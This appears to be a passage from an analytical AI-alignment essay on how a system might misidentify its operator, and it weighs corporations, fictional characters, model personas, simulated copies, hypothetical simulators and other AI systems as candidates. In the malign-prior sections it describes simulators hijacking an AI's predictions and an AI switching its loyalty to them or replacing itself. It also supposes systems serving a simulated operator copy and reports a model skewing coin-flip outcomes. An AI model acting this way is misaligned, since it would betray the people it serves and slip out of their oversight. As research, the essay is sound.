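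Yudkowsky's reply, Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences*, distinguishes tasks that can be divided among many people from tasks that can't. Boeing can design a far better airliner than any one of its engineers could, because thousands of people can work on different parts at once. But if a company the size of Microsoft had entered a Go tournament in 2010, it could have done little better than send its strongest player. Choosing a company's strategy is more like playing Go than designing an airliner, and companies often choose worse strategies than their smartest employee would. Hiring more people also doesn't make anyone think faster.

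On this view, a company can do no better than the best ideas its members can have and recognise. The World team had the same limit when it passed over Bacrot's move. *The UFAI among us* adds that companies are good at passing information down a hierarchy but bad at passing it up, so a good idea may never reach anyone who could use it.

Companies also pursue their goals less single-mindedly than the "slow AI" comparison implies. An executive may pass up a crime that would help the company, such as murdering a rival's chief executive, for fear of prison and because those who took the risk would get only part of the benefit. Yudkowsky grants that some companies, such as tobacco firms, have behaved psychopathically towards outsiders. But few will act against the personal interests of all their directors, employees and shareholders at once.

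AISafety.info's *Are corporations superintelligent* takes a middle position, using the philosopher Nick Bostrom's categories of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence thinks faster than people, a quality superintelligence thinks better, and a collective superintelligence combines many minds. Companies come closest to the collective kind, although Bostrom reserves the term for systems much more powerful than any existing group.

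Yudkowsky's limit depends on the members being human. *Intelligence explosion in organizations, or why I'm not worried about the singularity* counts an organisation's information technology as part of the organisation. If that is right, a company whose software produces better ideas than its staff do could exceed the limit, provided someone or something in the company recognised those ideas.

List compares companies with AI but doesn't claim that they are superhuman. In his account, agency can run on different hardware, biological in animals, electronic in robots and social in companies, so a group agent is a special case of AI that uses people as its parts. List also says that a profit-maximising firm may fit the economists' model of a rational, self-interested agent better than any human.

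Yudkowsky is right about strategy, and I think most readers of the chess games would agree. But a company can outscore the operator without having a better strategy than its chief executive, because designing airliners, paying wages and answering thousands of letters also count towards its score. A company with working procedures deserves most of that score, since it really does pursue goals and adapt when circumstances change. This makes it a real agent, though the wrong one, rather than a false positive.

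### The employee and the company

The company is also an unusual rival because the operator may be part of it. When the operator approves a customer's discount at work, the same keystrokes are an act of both the operator, who wants to go home, and the company, which wants to keep the customer.

List argues that an employee can help to cause what a company does without the company's action being the employee's own. In 1987, the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* sank in the English Channel, killing almost 200 people. An inquiry blamed sloppiness throughout the ferry company, but the courts found no individual responsible to a degree that seemed to match the harm. In List's view, members share responsibility for a group's act only if they knowingly carry it out, authorise it or design the organisation that produces it. The operator who approves the discount is carrying out the company's act,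 and someone higher up has authorised it.

A detector that looked only at the operator's keyboard could still confuse the company's goal with the operator's. Suppose the operator decides 100 discount requests in a month. The company gains if discounts go only to customers who would otherwise leave, and 90 of the decisions serve that goal. The operator also wants to avoid arguments and leave by six, and 95 of the decisions serve that goal. For simplicity, assume that the random policy decides each request by a coin flip, and that describing the company's goal takes 12 bits and describing the operator's takes 40.

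| Goal | Decisions that serve it | g | Cost of the goal | Net score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Increase the company's profit | 90 of 100 | 56 bits | 12 bits | 44 bits |
| Avoid arguments and leave by six | 95 of 100 | 74 bits | 40 bits | 34 bits |

The detector would identify the right person but attribute the company's goal to them. More observation would correct this particular mistake, because after 200 decisions at the same rates, the operator's own goal would score about 106 bits and the company's about 97.

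More observation may not help if the operator can affect their pay only through the company's profit. MacDermott and colleagues' result about intermediate variables implies that the operator will then seem at least as directed at profit as at pay. Distinguishing the two goals would require a situation in which they conflict. For example, the operator might discover that a simple program could do their job. Telling the boss would raise profits but put the operator's salary at risk.

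If the detector draws its boundary around the whole company, the operator is unlikely to score higher than the company. With 1,000 employees who each make 100 such decisions, 90% of them good for profit, the company would score about 53,000 bits. The company would probably also score higher than the operator under ADAM, because it has many specialists.

*PreDCA*'s rule that the operator's competence should fall within the human range would exclude a company this large. It might not exclude a small one, and it can't distinguish a company from its owner when the owner is the only employee, because the two have the same inputs and outputs and differ only in their goals.

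Even a perfect score wouldn't show whether the developers meant the system to serve the employee or the company. Proposals such as Kosoy's are meant to serve a human, so the company is the wrong choice even if it paid for the system. But a developer who sells office software to companies may intend the software to serve the company through its staff. In that case, a detector that picked the employee and adopted all of the employee's goals would be wrong.

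Whether the system serves the operator or the company may hardly matter on an ordinary day, because the operator's job is to do what the company wants. But if the operator uses the office computer to write a resignation letter, a system that served the operator would improve the letter, while one that served the company might start looking for a replacement while the letter was still a draft.

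## Simulated and fictional characters

Suppose the operator reads Sherlock Holmes stories at lunch. A system that predicts the operator must represent a person thinking about Holmes. If the system also learned from text, it will represent Holmes directly, because predicting the next line of a story requires some account of what the speaker believes and wants. An agent detector could then score Holmes along with the real people in the office.

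A world model can contain a character in three ways. It may only describe the character, as the printed stories describe Holmes. It may compute the character's choices to continue a story. Or it may simulate a person in enough detail to reproduce what they would do in any situation.

### Why Holmes would score so well

A detector could treat clues as Holmes's inputs, his accusations as outputs, and naming the culprit as the goal. Suppose Holmes solves 50 cases with eight suspects each. A random policy names the right suspect one time in eight, so each case adds 3 bits and g is 150 bits. A real detective who solved 25 of the 50 would score about 33 bits.

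Sherlock Holmes's deductions succeed more often than they would in reality because Arthur Conan Doyle could choose the culprit first and then put incriminating mud on his boots. In a real investigation, the mud might come from a neighbour's garden.

The score depends on what the detector keeps fixed when it replaces Holmes with a random policy. If it keeps the fictional crime fixed, random accusations usually fail and Holmes scores highly. If it keeps the author fixed, and the author would have made any accusation correct, then every policy does equally well and g is zero. The second comparison is better because the author is the part of Holmes's surroundings that really exists. An author can also make a clever villain overlook one detail in the last chapter, which may lower the villain's score below what the rest of the plot would justify.

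The printed Holmes is a false positive because it doesn't even have a complete policy. The book gives one action for each scene and doesn't determine what Holmes would have done if the clues had been different.

### Characters that a language model plays

A language model can supply choices that a fictional character never makes in the original text. It predicts the next word of a text, adds a word, and repeats. If someone changes the clues in a Sherlock Holmes story and asks the model to continue it, the model will generate a new accusation for Holmes to make.

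*Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) argues that language models infer the beliefs and goals of whoever seems to be writing, and illustrates this with a toy encyclopedia. Each article had a single author, who believed one set of claims, a second set, or both sets even where they conflicted. Andreas trained a small network on 10,000 articles without telling it who wrote which. Halfway through an article, the author's type could be identified from the network's internal state with 98% accuracy. When Andreas set the network's starting state to the average for authors who believed only the first set, 89% of its output matched that type.

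The encyclopedia contradicted itself, so Andreas concluded that the network as a whole was not an agent with coherent beliefs, although it could imitate authors who had them. A detector would therefore get different results depending on whether the boundary was around the network or one of the authors it imitates.

Competence can also vary between characters played by the same network. Andreas describes a test made up of questions whose most common answer online is wrong. With an ordinary prompt, a model answered truthfully about 38% of the time. The rate rose to 58% when the prompt attributed the answers to a careful "Professor Smith", and fell below 20% when the prompt contained conspiracy theories.

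Janus, a pseudonymous writer on AI, calls the model a simulator and its characters simulacra, and compares the simulator to the laws of physics. Those laws govern a student taking an exam, but the student's wrong answers are not failures of physics. On this view, a model trained to predict can simulate agents with any goal and any level of skill up to its own. It can simulate a detective and a murderer in the same scene without sharing either one's goal.

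In *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) adopted Janus's terms but warned against thinking of the model as an actor who has settled on one character. Their example is the game of 20 questions. A chatbot asked to think of an object doesn't normally choose one. It gives answers that fit its earlier ones, so if the player regenerates the final reply, it may name a different object that also fits. A detector would therefore have a range of possible characters to score early in a conversation, and fewer as the conversation continues.

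Shanahan and colleagues hold that the simulator has no goals of its own and that a character only plays at having them. But they add that this distinction matters less once a character can affect the world through tools such as email. The assistant on the operator's laptop, which may be such a character, does so when it deletes mail.

### What research on personas has found

Recent research suggests that a language model's characters have a basis in the network itself. Anthropic's page *persona vectors* describes patterns of activity inside a network that control its character traits. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) found that such patterns emerge early in training and then stay stable. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) defines a persona as the traits, values and style that persist across one speaker's documents, so that persona and situation together predict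 behaviour. A persona in this sense resembles a policy that serves a stable goal.

The character a model plays is less stable. According to *The Assistant Axis* (2026), a model's default helpful persona corresponds to one direction in its internal activity, and some ordinary conversations can make the model drift away from that persona. A detector that scores the assistant at two different times might therefore be scoring somewhat different characters.

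Models express the personas they receive. In *Disentangling Models from Personas in Heterogeneous LLM Simulations* (2026), researchers collected posts and comments written by AI agents with assigned personas. Given a text, a classifier picked the correct persona out of 43 in 32.6% of cases, compared with 2.3% by chance.

A language model can play a recognisable character without acting as that character would. In *ANIMASK*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) stopped 40 stories a little over halfway through and had six language models play the characters from there, with nothing directing the plot. Only seven of the 240 replays ended with a goal achieved. Most often, the characters kept their goals, avoided any irreversible move and waited.

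This is roughly what one would expect if characters owe their success to authors, but the models' own caution also contributed. At 3,846 decision points, the researchers compared each character's choice with the same model's choice without the persona. The persona demonstrably changed how hard the character pushed in fewer than one choice in five. In one choice in six, the persona called for pressing on where the model's default was to hold back. Yet when interviewed, the characters gave answers that fitted their personas, averaging between 87 and 96 out of 100. A detector that relied on what a character said about its goals could therefore be badly wrong about what the character would do.

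A language model can also make events turn out the way its character would want, as Conan Doyle did for Holmes. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, describe an AI assistant as a character, "the Assistant", that training selects from the many a model can simulate and then refines. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message from a user who was flipping a coin to choose the Assistant's task. Heads meant a probability problem, and tails meant a script for poisoning a city's water supply. The model had to finish the user's message by writing how the coin landed. It wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time.

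Across many variants of the experiment, the model gave a higher probability to the coin flip outcome that led to the Assistant's preferred task. Before its training as an assistant, the same model usually gave each outcome a probability of about 50%. A detector that assumed the coin was fair would count ten favourable flips in a row as 10 bits of competence, although the Assistant had done nothing.

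Marks and colleagues leave open where this kind of influence comes from. The network may be a neutral engine with a few adjustments, or it may contain something like an author with plans for the story. Such an author would be another rival, and a detector that examined only the character would miss it.

### When a simulated agent is present

Kosoy's detector would score a simulated agent only if the bridge transform found that the agent's program was running, meaning that the program's output affects the physical world.

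Suppose the assistant is continuing a Holmes story, and a program computes whether Holmes accuses the butler or the maid. If the program's answer is the butler, the word "butler" appears on the screen 90% of the time. If its answer is the maid, "butler" appears 30% of the time and "maid" the rest. Because these probabilities differ by 60 percentage points, Kosoy's framework gives a probability of at least 60% that the program is running, for a hypothesis that leaves the program's answer completely open.

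The framework can't give a useful upper limit, because a closer look at the world might always reveal some tiny detail that depends on the program. The transform can show that a computation is running but never that it isn't, so a detector's failure to find Holmes wouldn't prove that he was absent.

By this test, the printed Holmes is barely present, because at most the few choices that Conan Doyle worked out affected the text. A language model's Holmes is present whenever the model computes a choice for him. A complete simulation of a person is present in every situation that somebody simulates, and Kosoy would count it as a person. On Kosoy's view, any program known to behave identically to an uploaded human (a human mind running on a computer) is also an uploaded human.

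Rough simulations are harder to classify. Kosoy acknowledges that a rough simulation might not register as an agent, and that the theory may need a definition of a "coarse-grained agent". Kosoy also suggests that anything that meets this definition may be an actual agent with a similar goal, which would solve the problem. Many of the characters in a language model are probably rough simulations.

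### Two programs with linked outputs

The alignment researcher Martín Soto objected that the test can't distinguish some very different programs. Suppose a computer in the office searches for a model of a mathematical theory, a structure in which all the theory's axioms are true. It prints "yes" if it finds one within an hour and "no" otherwise.

A second program, which nobody has run, simulates a person in a room with a computer that searches the same theory for a contradiction. If the simulated computer finds one within an hour, it gives the person an electric shock. The person screams only if shocked, and the program outputs whether the person screamed.

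A theory that has a model can't contain a contradiction. Suppose we also know that one of the two searches will succeed in time. The office computer then prints "yes" exactly when the simulated person stays silent. If the second program had output a scream, the office computer would have printed "no", and the office would look different. The test therefore seems to imply that the office is simulating a person, although the office contains only a mathematical search. Soto concluded that the transform finds the programs whose outputs the world contains information about, which aren't always the programs the world runs.

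Kosoy replied that a real simulation of a person would run many computations besides that one output. The person might mutter or pace before the hour was up, and each of those actions is also an output. If the person had muttered something different after ten minutes, the atoms in the office would all be in the same places, so the transform would not detect the person there. Soto accepted this.

The reply rules out this example. Even if a detector did score the one shared output, a single yes-or-no answer provides at most 1 bit, and describing a goal takes more than that.

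But Soto's general point still holds, because the transform treats the two linked outputs alike. Kosoy also doesn't specify how many more outputs would make a person. A language model's character may produce thousands of sentences, far more than one scream, but no heartbeat and perhaps no private thoughts.

The difficulty grows if the link covers everything a detector would score. Suppose a program correctly predicts all of a person's words and movements from statistical patterns, without simulating a brain. The world then contains information about all those outputs, so the transform would find the person's program running, at least in the situations the predictor had considered. Kosoy can accept this, since programs that behave identically count as the same, but someone who thinks a person must have a particular kind of inner process would not. Either way, a detector built on Kosoy's test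 would find the operator wherever something predicted the operator well enough.

### The system's own prediction of the operator

One such predictor is inside the new system. Before closing a window on the operator's screen, the system may predict what the operator would type in response. If the prediction is good enough, the program that runs in the operator also runs in the system.

The simulated copy of the user also wants a finished report, a raise and a safe trip home, but it is a different object with a different history. The real user switched the system on and has worked beside it for weeks. The copy exists because the system is running it, perhaps for only a fraction of a second, and it has just seen a window vanish that is still open on the real screen.

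A perfect copy of the operator would have the same policy and therefore the same competence score, so checking that the score is within the human range wouldn't distinguish them. They may not even count as two agents in Kosoy's framework, because it doesn't define how many instances of a program the world is running.

This hardly matters for inferring goals while the copy is accurate, but an inaccurate copy is riskier. If the system predicted the operator the way Zhang and colleagues' models played their characters, the copy would hold back where the operator would press on, and the system might infer that the operator cared less about the raise. The system also chooses what the copy experiences. If it asked what the operator would want after winning a lottery, it might correctly infer the wishes of a hypothetical lottery winner rather than those of the actual operator.

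Even an accurate copy of the operator causes problems when the system starts to help. If the operator wants the report to reach a client, the system has to get it to the real client. But if the operator wants certain experiences, such as arriving home safely, the system could give them to the copy using far fewer resources. In the current version of Kosoy's framework, creating another copy of an agent that cares only about its own experiences can never make the outcome worse for that agent. This follows from a more general rule that running more computations is never worse. Kosoy considers the rule's apparent conflict with human preferences the strongest objection to the framework.

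Suppose builders are drilling next door and the operator wants quiet. The system could ask the builders to come back after six, or it could simulate a silent office for its copy of the operator and treat the wish as granted, even though the real operator can still hear the drilling.

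## Beings who might be simulating the world

A system that can simulate its operator may also consider whether someone is simulating the system. If so, the office doesn't exist. A computer in another universe calculates what the camera would show and which keys the operator would press, and sends the system the results.

An agent detector would rate the simulator as far more competent than any human, because the simulator chooses every key press and every pixel, while the operator chooses only what to type. If coin flips determined the pixels instead, the camera would show noise, so simulating a convincing office for one day could score millions of bits under g, Kosoy's early measure. Kosoy's later measure, ADAM, would limit the score if it left out running time, because a fairly short program might run the simulator's whole universe. If it included running time, the simulator would probably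 score far above a person.

The simulator also fits an obvious definition of the operator, "whoever causes these key presses". Arbital's *Distant superintelligences can coerce the most probable environment of your AI* (2016) warns about goals that refer to the causes of an AI's inputs, such as programmers at a keyboard. A distant superintelligence could try to take the programmers' place by making a simulation the most likely explanation of what the AI sees.

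There is no direct evidence of simulators, and a perfect simulation would look just like the real office. A system might believe in them anyway, because the simulation hypothesis may be simpler than the hypothesis that the office is real.

### The Solomonoff prior

A prior is a set of probabilities for hypotheses before any evidence comes in. In 1964, Ray Solomonoff proposed a prior that covers every hypothesis a computer can run. A program p that is ℓ(p) bits long gets a weight of 2^−ℓ(p), and the probability of a sequence x is the total weight of the programs that print it:

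P(x) = Σ 2^−ℓ(p), summed over every program p that prints x

To predict the digit after 0101, one compares P(01010) with P(01011). If the first is three times as large, the next digit has a 75% chance of being 0. According to *Learning Universal Predictors* (2024), a paper from Google DeepMind, this method quickly finds the process behind the data if a computer could run that process. But no computer can carry out the method exactly. AIXI, Hutter's ideal agent, uses P as its prior.

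The Solomonoff prior takes no account of how long a program runs. In *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (2020), Mark Xu lists four programs that could predict what someone will type:

- Simulate the person and their surroundings.
- Simulate the whole Earth and find the person.
- Simulate the whole universe from its beginning and find the person.
- Simulate a different universe, whose inhabitants simulate ours.

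Simulating the whole universe may take a shorter program than simulating the Earth, because the early universe was simpler than the Earth is now. But the program must then pick out one person's typing, which is complicated.

Simulating a different universe might make a program shorter, although it sounds even more wasteful. Xu imagines a version of the programming language Python in which people have to type every character ten times, except inside quotation marks. Python has a command that runs quoted text as a program, so the shortest way to write almost anything in the new language is to put ordinary Python in quotation marks and use that command. A simple universe full of intelligent agents might be a similar shortcut.

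### Christiano's argument

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano made the argument in 2016, in *What does the universal prior actually look like?* The argument starts with an AI that uses the Solomonoff prior to predict the input from a camera. The ordinary explanation of the input has to specify the laws of physics, where the camera is, and how it turns light into bits.

Agents may take very few bits to specify, because simple physical laws can produce life if they run for long enough. Life may spread until it controls most of its universe. The inhabitants may then discover that their physics is simple and conclude that their universe has a large weight in the Solomonoff prior. Anyone who uses the prior is in effect simulating their universe and treating some part of it as a prediction.

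The inhabitants could work out which parts of their universe are easiest to specify and write messages there. If it were a grid of cells, they might use the cell where everything began. They would simulate other universes, look for someone using the prior to make an important decision, and write out exactly what that person's AI had observed so far. Because these messages would match the observations, their universe would keep its weight while programs that predicted badly lost theirs. When the decision came, they would write a false prediction that led to the outcome they wanted.

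Xu uses the Game of Life, a grid whose cells live or die according to a few simple rules, to estimate how much information it takes to specify a universe with intelligent life. In a favourable programming language, the rules contain about 4 bytes of information. Xu allows 8 bytes, which is a guess, for a starting pattern that leads to intelligent life, and 2 bytes for a way to read out a cell. Xu's range for the whole universe is 10 to 1,000 bytes. An AI will have observed at least a million bytes by the time it makes an important decision.

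The table compares the two explanations of the office camera, using invented numbers of bits.

| What the program has to specify | Ordinary world | Simulation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A simple universe in which agents arise | 0 | 150 |
| Where to read the agents' messages | 0 | 40 |
| That the agents decide to try this | 0 | 10 |
| Our physics and how our universe began | 400 | 380 |
| This AI's camera and keyboard | 500 | 220 |
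| Total | 900 | 800 |

The agents add no bits, because their universe produces them. If one such universe in a thousand attempts a simulation, that adds about 10 bits. The simulation saves bits in the last two rows because the agents consider only universes that contain such AIs, and only AIs that make important decisions. The ordinary program, by contrast, has to distinguish this camera from every rock and dust cloud in the universe.

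Each bit saved doubles a program's weight, so saving 100 bits makes the simulation 2^100 times as probable as the ordinary world. But if the agents' universe took 350 bits to specify instead of 150, the ordinary world would be more probable by the same factor. The result depends on whether specifying the agents' universe takes fewer bits than it saves, and nobody knows either number.

Xu estimates part of the saving. The agents can concentrate on AIs whose version of the prior gives the agents' universe a short description, which Xu thinks improves their odds by a factor of a million to a billion. Ignoring unimportant decisions adds a factor of a thousand. Together these save 30 to 40 bits, but even a 14-byte description of a universe takes 112 bits. Most of the saving would have to come from the difficulty of specifying the camera and keyboard.

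### Systems that treat their own viewpoint as special

Kosoy thinks this difficulty is the root of the problem. When physicists call a theory simple, they mean its equations for particles or fields are simple. AIXI's hypotheses have to describe AIXI's own observations, so each one also needs bridge rules, which translate particles into pixels. These rules can be much more complicated than the physics. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* calls the problem "Cartesian privilege", because agents like AIXI in effect believe they occupy a privileged position in the universe.

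Kosoy gave Daniel Filan an example in *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022), an episode of the AXRP podcast. Someone throws a towel over an AI's camera, and every pixel goes black. The AI considers the hypothesis that the laws of physics change whenever all its pixels are black. A physicist would find this absurd, since the laws of nature don't depend on whether a towel covers one camera. But "all pixels are black" is a very short description of the AI's input, so the hypothesis needs only a few extra bits.

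The hypothesis that the world is a simulation can look attractive for the same reason. In a review of Xu's article, Kosoy imagines wizards who summon a godlike intelligence to save their world. It soon understands the world's physics, but can't explain why it is the summoned being instead of a milkmaid or a clump of water in the sea. Simulators interested in its point of view would explain this, so it decides that they are its real summoners and sets out to serve them instead of the wizards.

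In the office, the new system might consider why it receives the input from this camera. Under the ordinary hypothesis, this is an arbitrary fact that takes hundreds of bits to specify, whereas the simulation hypothesis explains it by the simulators' desire to influence this system.

Kosoy concludes that the danger doesn't depend on the details of the Solomonoff prior and would threaten any AI that prefers simple hypotheses, describes the world from its own viewpoint, and is clever enough to reason about what simulators might want. Kosoy proposes having the AI describe the world from no particular viewpoint and then search that world for its own program. The AI would then expect to observe whatever inputs the program receives there. The bridge transform does this search, so complicated bridge rules no longer count against the ordinary world. Kosoy also conjectures that AIs built this way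 would agree with other observers of the same world, and separately proposes discarding hypotheses with hostile precursors.

Not everyone accepts that the AI would be making a mistake. In *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (2025), Cole Wyeth says he once thought that if ideal reasoning gives serious weight to simulators, people should too. He changed his position partly because Solomonoff induction doesn't assume that it is running on a computer. Anything that reasons about our universe is part of it, so an AI shouldn't treat being inside a machine as unlikely. Doing so gives the simulation hypothesis an unfair advantage.

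### Whether simulators could and would do it

*Response to What does the universal prior actually look like* objects that the inhabitants of a program can't see which part of their universe it prints. If 80 instructions control the printing and each has three possible settings, there are 3^80 combinations, or about 2^127, and nothing inside the universe shows which is correct. The program is no more likely to print a conspicuous place than any other.

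Christiano replied that the agents don't need to know. They can write in many places at once, for example by arranging matter into star-sized patterns or controlling the most energetic events in their universe. The ordinary hypothesis has the same difficulty, because very few of the ways to read bits from our universe would pick out one particular camera. I think this reply shows that the objection applies to both hypotheses, but not that the agents' messages are easier to find than the camera.

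The agents also need a motive. Simulating other universes would take computing power they could use for things they value, and agents with opposite aims might cancel each other out. Xu answers that the computing power needed might be small compared with the resources of another universe. If a hundred groups wanted different outcomes, each could make the attempt with a probability of 1% and get a hundredth of the resources on average, which might still be worthwhile if the resources were vast. Each group would lose less than 7 bits by acting with a probability of only 1%.

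Wyeth lists further requirements. The agents' universe has to be simple and produce intelligent life fairly early, since specifying a very late time may take many bits. It needs a lot of computing power, and its inhabitants have to care about other universes. Our universe has to be something a computer could run. Xu points out that the argument needs only one suitable universe among all the possible ones, but each requirement still adds to the length of the program that describes that universe.

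In *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument?* (2024), the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist raises the different objection that agents inside a program can't compute the Solomonoff prior, so they can't simulate anyone who uses it. They could simulate people who use a practical substitute, but a practical method would favour programs that give answers quickly. It would give very little weight to a program that has to simulate whole galaxies before its inhabitants can send a message. The agents can therefore influence only the ideal prior, which they don't understand.

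Timing is also a problem. If the substitute method runs the agents' own universe, their simulation of the method contains a copy of themselves, which contains another simulation, and so on. Each layer runs more slowly than the one outside it, so by the time the agents see which of their actions the method reads, that action may be far in their past.

One reply compares the agents to one of ten experts advising a government. The expert can guess how the government will decide whom to trust without building a copy of it, and the agents might likewise reason about a method they can't run. nostalgebraist answered that small errors can sometimes change a problem completely. For example, engineers who ignore the thin layer of slow air next to an aircraft's wing will misjudge the forces on the whole wing. Nobody has produced a mathematical model that settles whether approximations matter this much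 for simulators.

Favouring fast programs doesn't entirely remove the danger. Xu describes an argument by the researcher Evan Hubinger that a fast program may itself search for and run other programs that nobody selected for speed. A reply to Wyeth points out that a strict time limit would also exclude a full simulation of our own universe, so the AI would have to rely on approximations whose behaviour is harder to predict.

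### Whether evidence would remove the hypothesis

No observation counts against a simulation that matches the real office exactly. A simulation loses weight only when it predicts an event that doesn't happen.

Suppose a system initially assigns a simulation 1,000 times the probability of the ordinary world, and assigns a 50% chance that simulators will intervene at any important moment. Each important moment that passes with nothing strange happening halves the odds of a simulation. After ten such moments the odds are about even, and after 20 they are about 1,000 to 1 against. If the odds started at 2^100 to 1, as in the table, reaching even odds would take 100 moments.

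In a discussion on Arbital, Christiano argued that after being wrong a hundred times, an AI should learn that it isn't in a simulation. People could limit the damage if they corrected each error and a small number of errors couldn't be disastrous. Another contributor replied that the AI's belief that it is in a simulation might be true. If a distant superintelligence ran a million copies of the AI, a method that removed only false beliefs would not remove this one.

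Wyeth gives a different reason to expect the problem to fade. A simulation hypothesis has to specify when the simulators will intervene, and only a limited number of moments have short descriptions. Such moments become rarer as time passes, but the problem may take many years to fade. Wei Dai, whom Wyeth quotes, suggests that simulators could get around this limit by stopping each simulation after its important moment and starting a new one from the present.

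The limit on a prediction market's losses also applies here, with programs in place of traders and their weights in place of starting wealth. If a 900-bit program predicts the camera perfectly, the Solomonoff prior's total loss can't exceed 900 bits. Giving the truth a probability of 2^−100 adds 100 bits to the loss, so the AI can make an error that bad at most nine times. But the limit doesn't control when the errors occur, so simulators could predict accurately until the decision that matters most and cause an error then.

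Simulators might need to cause only one error. Kosoy describes simulators who lead an AI to predict that something horrible will happen unless it replaces itself with a different AI. It does so, and the replacement serves the simulators. The original AI might have discovered that the prediction was false, but it no longer exists. Filan adds that an AI that always obeys a threat never tests whether the threat is real.

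### The argument without the Solomonoff prior

David Matolcsi's *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument* (2024) counts simulations instead of comparing program lengths. In his example, humanity must either fight a war against aliens or accept their demands, and it asks an AI which choice its president would approve of ten years later. The AI reasons that simulators could run millions of copies of this moment with little compute, each containing only the AI and its inputs, so it is probably in one of the copies. It guesses that the simulators' values are closer to the aliens', so it expects them to show it a satisfied president if humanity gives in, and it recommends giving in.

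A farmer who loses their planet to the aliens objects that nobody would simulate a farmer's life in such detail just to influence an AI. The AI agrees that the objection would be sound if the farmer existed. They reach different conclusions because the farmer has evidence of their own existence that the AI lacks. An operator in the office would also have evidence of their own existence that the new system lacks, and could not convey it by typing.

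Matolcsi's main remedy is to weight probabilities by what is at stake. Suppose there are 1,000 simulated AIs for every real one, but the real AI's decision affects a million times as much. The possibility that the world is real then carries 1,000 times as much weight as the possibility that it is simulated, even though the world is probably simulated. This is sensible for an agent that already has a goal, but a system that gets its goal from its operator can't judge what is at stake until it has decided who the operator is.

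A reply to Wyeth proposed that the AI refuse to do what simulators want, so that they have no reason to simulate it. Others answered that an AI can't set its beliefs aside, because it needs them to choose any action. A designer could still build the refusal into the system, but would have to define "simulation" in terms that apply to whatever world model the system later learns.

### If only idealised systems are at risk

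Most participants doubt that the argument matters in practice. Wyeth guesses that the Solomonoff prior probably isn't malign "in practice", and Matolcsi expects more ordinary problems to matter first. According to one reply to nostalgebraist, the danger is specific to designs in which people program a separate module to work out where the AI is and make the AI accept its answer without question. An AI that learned to reason the way language models do could reject the conclusion, as people do. Kosoy disagrees, and Xu reports that Christiano has made roughly the same argument about neural networks.

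The sceptics are probably right about today's language models, which don't choose their goals by calculating the most probable cause of their inputs. But a system that searches its world model for its operator does something very close to that. It may be one of the few practical designs the argument applies to, even if the argument is wrong about AI in general.

If only ideal systems are at risk, designers could use an approximation that never considers simulators. They would then need evidence about the approximation itself, because an ideal system proven to find the most probable cause of the key presses might find a simulator. They would need to check again whenever they gave the system more computing power. Ordinary tests would give little warning, because a system that believed in a perfect simulation would make the same predictions as one that didn't.

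A detector that multiplies each agent's score by the probability that the agent exists could rank an improbable simulator above the operator. If the detector gives a simulation a probability of 1%, a simulator with a million bits would get 10,000, while an operator with 100 bits would get 99. The detector should instead first decide which world is probable, then compare only the agents in that world.

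If the world is not a simulation, the simulator is a false positive, because no such agent exists. Even if the simulator does exist, it is the wrong agent for the system to serve. The developers meant the system to serve the person at the keyboard, who would still want a quiet office if they and the system were in a simulation.

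## Other AI systems

The office already contains at least two other AI systems: the assistant that sorts mail on the operator's laptop and the chess engine that the colleague next door plays at lunch. Both pursue goals, often better than a person would, so a detector that gives them high scores has not produced false positives, even though these systems are the wrong agents.

### A chess engine

A detector could treat the opponent's moves as the engine's inputs, its own moves as outputs and winning as its goal. Suppose the engine has 32 legal moves on each turn and four are good enough to win. A random policy picks one of those four with probability 1/8, so each turn adds 3 bits to g, and a 40-move game adds 120 bits. A yes-or-no decision by the operator can add at most 1 bit.

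A description of the goal "win at chess" has to include the rules, so it takes some space. If it takes 4,000 bits, the engine offsets them in 34 games, and after 1,000 games its net score is 116,000 bits. "Get home safely" would probably take far more bits to describe, since the rules of chess are much simpler than a definition of a home.

The engine would get a low score if ADAM ignored running time, because a short program that tried every possible continuation would play perfectly. The engine would get a high score if ADAM counted running time.

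The chess engine's high score is justified because it compares the consequences of different moves and finds another way to win if its opponent does something unexpected. Its agency is narrow, though, because it wouldn't adapt to a rule change that nobody had programmed into it. If the new system took the engine as its operator, the system would devote itself to winning chess games, and it might find the colleague a job elsewhere and bring in a weaker player.

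### Depth or breadth

How much a chess engine's narrowness lowers its score depends on how the detector combines different tasks. ADAM takes the maximum over all possible goals, so the engine's inability to do anything else doesn't lower its score. Legg and Hutter's measure averages over environments, so excelling only at chess adds very little to the engine's score.

Suppose a detector scores agents on 1,000 equally important tasks, including chess. The engine scores 116,000 bits at chess and zero on the rest, an average of 116. The operator scores 150 on every task. The engine ranks far higher if the detector uses each agent's best score, but the operator ranks higher if it uses the average. Averaging suits a detector meant to find people, since people do many things moderately well, but its drawback is that the newest AI systems do too.

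Adding up bits hides the difference between depth and breadth. The evaluation organisation METR explains in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that solving 1,000 separate one-hour maths problems isn't a 1,000-hour task, because many people could share the work. Debugging a complicated program is harder to split up, because each repair reveals problems that make sense only to someone who remembers what they have already tried. Under g, 1,000 easy successes can count for as much as one long, difficult success.

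### What AI agents can do at the end of 2026

The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on a broad range of real freelance projects, such as floor plans and animated advertisements. Human evaluators judge whether each result is at least as good as a paid professional's work. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects when the index came out in October 2025, and Claude Fable 5 later reached 15.8%. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports 41.3% for that model, released in November 2026, compared with 21.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 20.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

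Fable 5.2 still fails on most projects, but the index compares it with a different specialist on each one. An office worker asked to redesign an engagement ring, animate an advertisement for a tree surgeon and draw plans for a bathroom would probably match the professionals much less than 40% of the time.

AI agents look weaker in an ordinary job. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the group's standard for an employee.

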